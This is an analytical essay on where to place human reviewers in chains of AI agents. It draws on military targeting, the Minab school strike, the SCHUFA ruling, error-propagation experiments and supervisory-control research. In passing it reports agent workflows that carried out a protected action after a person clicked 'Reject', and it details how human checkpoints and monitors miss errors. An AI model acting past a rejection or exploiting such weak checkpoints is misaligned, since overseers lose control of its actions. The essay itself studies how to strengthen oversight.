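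This reply depends on a claim about speed and volume that the paper supports with reasons but no measurements. The claim is plausible for a battle with hundreds of sensors. But the reply mostly fails where the work can wait and the source material is readable. An insurer, for example, can hold a refusal letter for a day while someone reads the file, and the original form takes a few minutes to read.

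Davidovic argues that data fusion can be the main reason for an outcome, even though it happens early and a human still makes the final decision. In Davidovic's example, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person with murder. Although the prosecutor wrote and filed the papers, the main reason for the wrongful charge is the officer's selection of evidence.

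The analogy undermines oversight by a person who can only approve what an agent has selected, but it does not rule out every final decision. A prosecutor who can question witnesses and request the full file has a chance to discover the alibi, and if they use that chance, their judgment becomes part of the explanation for the outcome. Davidovic does not discuss how rejecting a proposal differs from approving one. A person's decision to reject a proposed target usually explains why no strike took place, even if they saw only a summary, but a decision to approve it on the same information may explain very little. A final reviewer can therefore prevent some harm without deciding what the chain proposes.

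Davidovic calls a final sign-off on data that agents have fused "little more than window-dressing", but considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She advises governments to stop treating human judgment as a central safeguard where it cannot be effective, and to work instead on testing, guardrails and limits on how far removed a person may be from the outcome.

### Targeting before AI agents

The police officer in the analogy is human, and so were the analysts who prepared targets for commanders before anyone used language models. Commanders have always reasoned from material that someone else selected. If that alone were enough to remove human control, few modern strikes would have been under human control.

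Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, made this the starting point for thinking about autonomous weapons. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that the debate pays too little attention to how armed forces choose and strike targets, and that it should centre on the targeting process. A short case study, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), follows a piloted F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs on a planned attack against a military compound. Long before take-off, other people have identified the compound, fixed its coordinates, estimated the civilian harm and chosen the weapon. The pilot flies to a point from which the bomb can reach those coordinates, and may never see the target.

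Control over an airstrike is spread across a process in which many people each judge a part. The pilot is usually seen as the human in the loop because they are the last person to act before the bomb falls, but they cannot check most of what makes the attack lawful or unlawful.

When control is spread across a process, everyone may assume somebody else exercised it. Under a Dutch proposal known as the "wider loop", commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, consider this too permissive and doubt that one formula can fit every weapon and every use. Ekelhof's account seems accurate about who does what, but it doesn't establish that human involvement somewhere in the process is enough, because the person involved may have had nothing to do with the step that determined the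 outcome.

In American targeting doctrine, the commander's decision comes two phases after officers assess whether an object is a lawful target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment afterwards. Officers assess lawfulness during target development, when they are supposed to confirm the object's current status from several kinds of intelligence and not just accept a label from a database.

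### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Just Security reports at least 165 deaths. The school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off, the watchtowers removed, public entrances opened and a sports field marked out. Munitions experts found the missile fragments consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war.

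The only accounts of how the school came to be on a target list come from reporting, most of it based on unnamed officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) described preliminary findings that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given the building a military "target coding" and passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to Just Security, officers there reportedly used the old coding to produce coordinates without checking it against current images.

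Reports in September added that an American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage. According to the same summary, officials described over-reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. Some staff at Central Command had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets.

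A Palantir spokesperson said the company was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in the intelligence. This does not contradict the report that some staff relied on Maven to identify such flaws. If both are accurate, the officers relied on the software for a check that its maker never agreed to provide.

AI's role is also disputed. Maven played a large part in the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to a Pentagon official, Maven combined radar, drone and satellite data into one picture, identified the best-placed unit for each strike and generated plans of attack. But sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that people made the error. They said the base would have been a fixed target on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and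 that AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true if human analysts created the wrong label and others later trusted the software to catch it.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, which members of Congress demanded in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November. The public therefore has no official account of what Maven displayed about the building, who approved the target, or whether anyone reassessed it between the first missile and the next two.

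The reported facts suggest that the outcome was decided when the building was labeled. Military experts told Albergotti that anyone who had identified it as a school would have removed it from the list, so a correct label would have changed the result. Later reviewers had some chance to notice the error, which an internet search would have revealed. They normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looks wrong. But they had only outdated information, which gave them little reason for suspicion, and it is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison. Just Security observes that the military lawyers who review targets would have been in the same position, since a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error.

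Minab is therefore good evidence that human approval of a target may not explain why it was chosen. It is much weaker evidence for Davidovic's claim about language-model agents, because people reportedly made the decisive error and no public account shows an agent interpreting data about the school. Such errors are also older than AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error.

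Speed also reduces the chance that a later reviewer will notice. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described the time operators have to review each target as "exceedingly small".

### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same problem in a case about a refused loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender had refused credit to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The score estimated from personal data how likely OQ was to repay. SCHUFA disclosed its method only in broad terms and argued that it only supplied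 information, while its customers made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU rejected that division of labour. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Nobody doubted that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The hard question was whether a score could count as a decision, and there the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases.

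The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which usually does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, could refuse to explain on the grounds that it had made no decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that supply scores, and that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual does not invoke it. The prohibition has exceptions, and data protection law also creates other duties.

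The ruling fits the insurer's chain quite well. Suppose an outside firm ran the assessment agent and sent the insurer the probability that a claim falls under an exclusion. If the insurer refused nearly every claim with a high probability, the firm's output could be the decision, even though one of the insurer's employees signed each letter. When one company runs the whole chain, there is no third party, and whether the refusal is solely automated depends on how much the company's reviewers contribute.

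The Court did not provide a measure of "strongly" and left national courts to judge it on the facts. Counting how often people agree with the output is not sufficient. The agents make no material error in 980 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims, so a perfect reviewer with unlimited time would agree with them 98% of the time, while a reviewer who approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. To tell the two apart, a court or an auditor would have to look at the 20 claims that the agents got wrong, because the reviewers' decisions differ only there.

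The judgment also doesn't settle how far back along a chain a decision can lie. SCHUFA's score was a number about a person, and it almost directly determined the lender's answer. The words "dripping pipe" described some plumbing, and another agent turned them into an exclusion before they reached the reviewer. Those words decided the claim by the auditor's test, but a policyholder asking a court to treat them as the decision would be asking it to go a step further than the Court of Justice did for OQ.

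## Choosing where the human sits

The auditor now knows that the extraction agent's entry determined the water-damage refusal, but the insurer still has to decide where to put its two reviewers. They don't have time to check every entry, and if they checked only entries, they would miss any mistakes the assessment agent makes afterwards. For each possible position, the insurer has to compare what a reviewer could still change with what the earlier agents have already decided.

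### Six positions along the chain

A *checkpoint* is a point in the chain where work waits for a person's decision. People can also act before the chain starts and after it has finished, which makes six positions in all.

| Position | At the insurer | What the person can still change | What is already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The director decides which claims the agents handle and caps payments | Everything about the chain | Nothing, but no claim has arrived yet |
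| Approving the plan | Someone approves the orchestrator's steps for a claim | Which agents work and what each one receives | Little, but the facts are still unread |
| Checking a handoff | A reviewer compares the extraction agent's entry with the form | The entry, before other agents build on it | Whatever the agent discarded, unless the reviewer has the source |
| Approving an irreversible act | A reviewer releases or holds a refusal letter | Whether the act happens | The options that earlier agents dropped |
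| Checking the final output | A reviewer reads the finished case file | The file, and any act still pending | Every act that agents took on the way |
| Auditing afterwards | Someone samples closed claims each month | Future claims, and some past ones | Time, and customers who gave up |

A person who sets the goal has the most power over the chain but the least over any single claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop", which is close to being in command. A person in this position can oversee any number of cases but learns late about harm to individuals.

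A person who approves the plan is one step closer to the individual case. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer as a person would, recommends a preview of the plan before any consequential step. At the insurer, someone reading the plan carefully could have noticed that the assessment agent would not receive the policyholder's form. But the plan would otherwise have looked sensible, because the mistake about the pipe had not happened yet. The person's approval also doesn't cover changes the orchestrator makes to the plan halfway through.

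The last checkpoint before an irreversible act is useful only if the person's decision controls whether the act happens. *Guarded Commits* (2026) explains how that control can be lost. The person who approved a software change used to hold the login that carried it out. Now the agent may hold that login while the person reviews the change in another window, so the agent can proceed without approval. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four publicly available workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out a protected action after a person had clicked "Reject".

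At the invented insurer, the final output and the irreversible act come at nearly the same point, because the chain ends with a letter. In other chains they are far apart. If the assessment agent had reported the water damage to a database shared with other insurers, a reviewer could still hold back the letter, but other companies might already have seen the report.

An audit can still repair some of the damage, although rolling back a system can restore a file but not recall a message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) traces an agent's act through seven stages, from the permission for it to the affected person's chance to contest it, and warns that one missing connection breaks the path. For example, a customer cannot use a company's complaints procedure without a reference that identifies the agent's action.

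The insurer must also decide who calls in the person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes checkpoints that the designer fixes in advance, requests from an uncertain agent, and reviews that the orchestrator starts when it detects something unusual, such as rising costs. The last two are forms of *escalation*, sending a case from an agent or an automatic check to a person. In that design, an agent's request goes to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person sees it. Escalation saves time but fails when the agent does not notice a problem. In the reruns, the assessment agent almost never questioned "dripping pipe", so the insurer needs at least one checkpoint that does not depend on an agent's uncertainty.

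### Four stages of automation

Human factors researchers studied this choice long before AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital might fully automate a diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, or do the reverse. Automation also changes the work people do rather than just removing some of it. For example, a claims handler who used to assess claims now reviews an agent's assessments.

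The extraction agent gathers information, the assessment agent analyses it and the payment agent acts. The insurer's chart has no step for choosing, because a finding that an exclusion applies leads straight to a refusal. The insurer has to add that step if it wants a person to choose.

Some evidence supports keeping people at this stage. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. With more automation, people and machines together did better while the automation worked (+0.51), but people did worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). Both effects were larger (+0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments that compared automating the analysis with automating the choice. Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever a takeover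 matters because, they argue, actively choosing keeps a person aware of the situation.

The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, since apparently only two of those six experiments measured a takeover. Most participants in the 18 studies were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where many interacting parts produce the system's behaviour.

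Applying the result to a chain raises a further problem. A breakdown is obvious, but "dripping pipe" looked like a normal entry, so a claims handler who relied on it to choose between paying and refusing would probably also have refused. Leaving the choice to a person preserves their skill and attention but does not correct the information they are given.

### An experiment with planted errors

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how errors in that information become harder to find. They built a chain of four agents to write financial analyses. A Researcher took figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into prose, and a Reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer never saw the filings.

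Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions and planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one of their illustrations, Boeing's cost of goods sold goes from the true $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves a well-argued report.

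A separate model, GPT-4o, then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's text without access to the correct figures. It detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the Researcher's text, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. A simple program that compared numbers with the correct values did better, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Neither method found 82 of the 346 errors in the final text. Most of the decline came before the Reviewer, as the agents turned figures into calculations and then into a narrative. Stronger models also missed errors. The best one tested caught 87.0% even in the Researcher's text, since a plausible dollar figure gives little reason for suspicion without the filings to check it against.

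In another experiment, Singh and Pawar used *gates*, automatic checks that can block or flag work at a handoff. They compared a chain with no checks, one with a single check after the last agent, and one with a gate at each of the three handoffs.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
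| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. The contrast between 58.4% and 16.2% is a poor measure of timing, though, because the gates passed their corrections on, while the check at the end could flag errors but by design had no later agent to receive a correction. A person at the end who can return a report is therefore in a much better position than this check was. The comparison program could still detect 67.1% of the errors in the final text of the first experiment, so that text still contained the evidence needed to find most of them.

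The design also favoured early checks because every error entered after the first agent. It therefore could not test the particular advantage of a late check, which is catching the later agents' own mistakes. The decline from 72.0% to 50.9% is better evidence for checking early, at least for errors that begin early.

The gates were also automated number matchers rather than people. They had access to reference values, which is why only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct figure. An insurer could build a similar check for the amount on a plumber's invoice, but it has no reference value for the cause of a leak, and a matcher would accept "dripping pipe". Even with the right answer available, correction was unreliable. In 87 of the 266 cases, the gate removed the wrong figure but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one. These gaps account for much of the lower quality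 score, which measured internal consistency and not whether the figures were true.

### Why three gates did not multiply

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for a chain of *n* agents with a gate at each handoff:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

Here *s* is the share of errors that a gate misses. The gates stopped or flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors (their *catch rates*), so they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The formula gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%.

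They compare this prediction with the share of errors that survived into the final reports, 16.2%, and attribute the gap to numbers that agents had rounded or written in another format. But multiplying the miss rates estimates the share of errors that get past every gate, which was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. Fewer errors reached the final reports because agents sometimes dropped a wrong number on their own. Nearly 40% of the planted errors disappeared this way even in the chain with no checks.

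The formula fails because it treats the gates' misses as independent. The first gate missed 85 errors. At their usual catch rates, the later gates would have stopped about 48 of these, but they stopped only 5. All the gates used the same method, so an error written in a form that the first gate missed was likely to get past the others too. The correct calculation multiplies the first gate's miss rate by the share of its misses that the later gates also miss, which gives 0.246 × 80/85, or 23.1%.

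The third gate's catch rate is low partly because it is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of them were still in the text by then. The gate flagged somewhat less than half of those that remained. That is worse than the first gate, but it doesn't support Singh and Pawar's interpretation that errors embedded in prose are almost impossible to recover.

Human checks can overlap too, and a second one is worth much more if it uses different information. If the insurer's second reviewer reads the same summary as the first, the second approval adds almost nothing, because the summary leaves out the burst pipe and both reviewers will miss it.

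### When later agents can see the source

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a chain whose later agents could go back to the original question, unlike those in Singh and Pawar's chain, which could not return to the filings. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved it with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed both. Barrak tested eight arrangements of three models on 673 questions in logic, programming and school examinations.

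As the planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong first answer in 0.79% of the programming cases, while GPT-4o did so in 40.49% of the examination cases. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. Reid and colleagues cite this result and add that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Barrak's published repair rates, between about 1% and 10%, appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that were already right. On the examination questions, GPT-4o was the planner in 526 cases and answered 213 of them wrongly, but only about 84 of the final answers were wrong. The later agents must therefore have repaired at least 129 of the 213 errors, or about 60%.

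The method of assigning blame also favours the conclusion that planners matter most. If all three agents are wrong, Barrak blames the planner, even though the executor and the critic also had the question and could have answered it correctly. The planner does matter, but probably less than the blame figures suggest.

Singh and Pawar's agents lost the source and seldom had a way to recover it, while Barrak's agents kept it and repaired most of the errors in the hardest case. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it agrees with the insurer's reruns, in which attaching the policyholder's form prevented most of the refusals. An organisation may gain as much from passing the source to later agents as from placing a person earlier in the chain. Today's models are much stronger than those in either experiment, so the exact rates will not carry over.

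### Where errors are hardest to undo

A common rule is to put people where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, apply it to a chain of agents that develops economic theory. They ask how much work it would take to reverse each decision late. The equilibrium concept, the assumption about how the people in a model respond to one another, would take the most because every later proposition and proof depends on it. The chain therefore always stops until a researcher chooses one. An exaggerated interpretation at the end can wait, since the researcher can simply rewrite it.

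A step in the chain can be hard to undo for two reasons, which can put the human checkpoint in different places. A refusal letter is hard to undo because it has an effect outside the chain. An act like this calls for a checkpoint just before it happens. The equilibrium concept is hard to undo because so much later work rests on it, although nothing has left the researchers' computer. The extraction agent's entry is similar, since every later agent relies on it. Steps like these call for a checkpoint at an early handoff.

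How much weight each deserves depends on how long the work takes to redo. An economist who discovers after a month of proofs that the equilibrium concept was wrong loses a month of work. The insurer's agents can reassess a corrected claim in minutes, so an early error there is easy to undo if somebody finds it before the letter goes out.

Zhu and colleagues tested their chain against ordinary use of the same model on five economic problems. Two evaluators, who did not know which system had produced which paper, preferred the chain with checkpoints on four of them. They rated its usefulness 3.10 on average, against 2.60 for ordinary use. On the fifth problem, the chain had oversimplified the economic mechanism. Five problems is a small sample, and the test compared an entire arrangement of agents, gates and checkpoints with none, so it cannot show that the hard stop was in the best place.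 The gates were language models that could diagnose a fault but never certify a result, so a "pass" meant only that the gate had not found the fault it checked for.

### The theory of minimal oversight

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to turn placement into a calculation. Suppose an agent is right in a share *r* of cases, and a reviewer looks at all of its work and corrects a share *c* of the errors. The share of correct results after review is:

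q = r + (1 − r) × c

The next agent takes that corrected work as its input, and poor input limits what even a good agent can achieve. Azevedo advises using limited review time where it would most improve the final result, which may not be where an agent makes the most errors. The insurer's summary agent, for example, might write poor summaries every day without changing any payment.

For a chain with a single reviewer, the formula does not support Azevedo's recommendation to improve quality upstream first. Azevedo's reason is that each improvement protects everything after it, but a reviewer placed later can catch the mistakes of more agents. For example, a chain might have two agents, each right 90% of the time when its input is right, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors. If the reviewer sits after the first agent, 97% of that agent's work goes forward correct, and 87.3% of the final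 results are correct. If the reviewer sits after the second agent, review raises the share of correct results from 81% to 94.3%.

This answer assumes that the reviewer catches errors equally well in both places. Azevedo's model holds catch rates fixed, but Singh and Pawar found that catch rates fall along the chain. In the two-agent example, the early position becomes better only if the late catch rate drops below about 33%. If nearly all errors begin with the first agent, a much smaller drop is enough. Anyone choosing a position therefore needs to know where errors begin, how well a person would catch them at each point, and how many the person would have time to see.

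Azevedo tested the theory only in simulations, including one that reconstructed a software workflow. The model also assumes that agents' errors are independent, an assumption that failed for Singh and Pawar's gates. Azevedo's warning about *masking*, in which good correction can hide a weak agent, does not depend on these details. If an agent is right in two thirds of cases and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent no longer needs the reviewer. Azevedo recommends recording each agent's results both before and after correction.

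### A placement for the insurer

To compare positions, the insurer needs more detail about its 20 daily errors. Suppose the agents refuse 120 of the 1,000 claims, 12 of them wrongly. Nine of the 12 wrongful refusals begin with the extraction agent and three with the assessment agent. The other eight errors are wrong payments. Suppose also that a reviewer who sees the policyholder's form catches 75% of wrongful refusals, and a reviewer who sees only the summary catches 10%. All these figures are invented.

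| Where the two reviewers sit | Wrongful refusals they see per day | Wrongful refusals they stop |
|---|---|---|
| After the extraction agent, with the form, on 180 random claims | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| After the assessment agent, with the form, on all refusals | 12 | 9 |
| Before the letter goes out, with only the summary | 12 | 1.2 |
| Before the letter goes out, with the form | 12 | 9 |

The earliest position does badly because nobody yet knows which claims the chain will refuse, so reviewers spend most of their time on claims that will be paid. The usual final sign-off does just as badly because reviewers have too little information. Once they have the form, reviewing before or after the summary agent makes little difference to these figures. Directly after the assessment agent is still the better place, because reviewers read the policyholder's account before seeing a fluent summary that could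 sway them, and any correction carries through to the summary and the letter.

Refusals should have a fixed checkpoint. Whenever the assessment agent proposes a refusal, the chain waits for a person to review it, even if no agent is uncertain, and the payment agent cannot send a letter without that person's approval. In the water-damage claim, the reviewer would see "dripping pipe" beside the policyholder's own account of the burst.

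Reviewing the 120 refusals takes 480 of the reviewers' 720 minutes, which leaves time for 60 other claims. A gate after the extraction agent can compare dates and amounts with the form and the invoice, and escalate up to 30 mismatches a day. It should also block any entry about the cause of a loss that doesn't quote the policyholder. This requirement doesn't establish whether the entry is right, but it keeps the evidence available to the assessment agent and the reviewer.

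The reviewers can use the remaining 30 places to audit a random sample of paid claims. They would find a wrong payment only about once every four days, too seldom to prevent many losses, but over several months they would learn how often the agents overpay. The insurer accepts this because it can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, while a wrongly refused customer may never complain. A company whose agents paid large sums to strangers would have reason to reverse these priorities.

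The director stays in command, but nobody needs to approve the plan for each routine claim. The director can approve a standard plan once, in which the assessment agent always receives the original form, and require the orchestrator to escalate any departure from it. The insurer should then rerun a sample of claims, because giving the agent the form may prevent many of the nine extraction errors before a reviewer sees them.

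This placement works only if the number of refusals stays manageable. At four minutes each, 200 refusals a day would take 800 minutes, and the two reviewers would have to leave some letters waiting or start to hurry.

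## How much one person can oversee

Since the 1940s, psychologists and engineers have studied people who monitor machines. Their results suggest that the insurer's plan is optimistic in assuming that two people can review claims for six hours a day and examine the last one as carefully as the first.

### Supervisory control and fan-out

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this kind of work *supervisory control*. In the 1960s he studied how someone on Earth could operate a machine on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back, so steering every movement is slow. It works better to send the machine a goal, let it handle the movements and then look at the result. Sheridan later listed five functions of the supervisor: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from experience.

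At the insurer, the director plans and instructs, the reviewers monitor and intervene, and all three should learn. Planning for a thousand claims takes the director hardly longer than planning for ten, but every extra claim gives the reviewers more to monitor. Work with coding agents is divided similarly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that in a typical coding session people make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the execution decisions.

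Robotics researchers turned the limit on monitoring into a formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the fact that a robot needs a person only some of the time. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long the robot works acceptably while nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The robot therefore takes up this share of the person's attention:

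share = IT / (IT + NT)

If one robot takes up a sixth of someone's attention, that person can handle six of them. The number of robots one person can handle is called *fan-out* (FO), and it is the inverse of the share:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

An agent that works alone for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs four minutes of help (its interaction time) has a fan-out of six. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time to two minutes raises the fan-out to 11. However, increasing the neglect time can also increase the interaction time. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take more time than its independence saves.

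The formula treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides it into four parts: checking all the robots to see which needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Checking takes longer with more robots, and recalling takes longer when the robots are in more varied situations. Olsen and Wood also found that neglect times measured without a user were too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot.

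Robots also have to wait for people. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the agent in the example waits six minutes each time before anyone helps it, its fan-out drops from six to three. Part of the wait is time in a queue while the person is busy with another agent. The rest occurs because the person has lost *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, and hasn't noticed that the agent needs help.

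Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation. Twelve people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Some had only a table of times and targets. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in a queue, 82 seconds while the person dealt with its problem, and 264 seconds because the person had not noticed the problem. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% in the most automated version and by up to 67% in the others.

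Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula also counts unnoticed waiting as time the person spent working, which is debatable. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. The most useful finding is that the longest delays came from not noticing a problem, which hiring faster workers would not have fixed.

### Where the formula fails for a chain

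Fan-out assumes that the machines are identical and work independently, and that somebody can tell when one has stopped performing acceptably. A simple robot hits a tree and stops, but the extraction agent wrote "dripping pipe" and moved on to the next claim at its normal speed. If the insurer measured neglect time by how long the chain runs before asking for help, the result might be days, and the formula would allow one person to supervise hundreds of chains. Olsen and Goodrich describe a milder form of the problem, in which a robot approaches its target quickly while driving into a dead end.

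Unlike independent robots, agents in a chain depend on each other, so when one stops, the later ones soon run out of work. If each of the insurer's five agents needed help once an hour, at random moments, the chain would run for an average of only about 12 minutes between interruptions.

Each interaction also takes longer, since the reviewer may have to consult several agents' logs. If the reviewer then corrects an early entry, the later agents must run again, and somebody may have to check the new result. A fan-out calculated for agents working separately will therefore usually be too high for a chain.

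### Two reviewers and a thousand claims

For the insurer, it is simpler to start from the reviewers' available time, which is enough to spend 43 seconds on every claim or to review 180 claims carefully. Suppose a careful review catches 80% of all material errors, slightly more than the 75% assumed for wrongful refusals, because wrong payments are easier to spot. If the reviewers checked 180 claims chosen at random, they would stop about three of the day's 20 errors, compared with 3.6 if they caught every error in those claims.

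| How the reviewers use their time | Errors in the claims they see | Catch rate | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds on every claim | 20 | Unknown | 2.9 if the rate is 14% |
| 4 minutes on 180 random claims | 3.6 | 80% | 2.9 |
| 4 minutes on all 120 refusals | 12 | 75% | 9 |

If a reviewer skimming at 43 seconds per claim caught just one error in seven, skimming every claim would catch as many errors as carefully reviewing a random sample. Careful review alone is therefore not much better than skimming, and most of the gain comes from choosing which claims to review.

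The figures in the table also depend on reviewers working at full capacity. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Six hours of review in an eight-hour shift is 75%. The threshold comes from studies of people supervising vehicles, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests the insurer has no spare capacity.

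Refusals don't arrive evenly either. If they arrive at random and take varying lengths of time to review, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three minutes when two reviewers share 120 refusals a day. At 95% of capacity, or 171 refusals, the wait is 37 minutes. Saephan and Sadler's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* applies queueing theory to teams of remote pilots who share a larger number of aircraft. A refusal letter can wait longer than an aircraft in trouble, so the greater danger at the insurer is that reviewers see the queue and start spending only two minutes on each claim.

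### Why careful reviewers miss errors

Even with enough time, a reviewer who sees the agents' answer first is at risk of automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

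Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. A claims handler who reads "exclusion applies" before reading the policyholder's form is in a similar position.

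Attention also declines over time. Norman Mackworth studied this during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved in small steps around a blank dial and to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours. Insurance claims are more varied than Mackworth's dial, so the decline may be slower, but six hours is much longer than his two-hour test.

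People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and answer "no" more readily. The effect also occurs in clinical work. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues slipped known cases into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases were positive.

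This gives the insurer another reason to concentrate on refusals. Errors occur in 2% of all claims and 0.9% of payments but 10% of refusals, so a reviewer of refusals finds one often enough to keep expecting them. Improving the chain weakens this advantage. If giving the assessment agent the original form prevented all nine extraction errors, only three of the 120 refusals would be wrong, and the reviewers would probably miss a larger share of those three.

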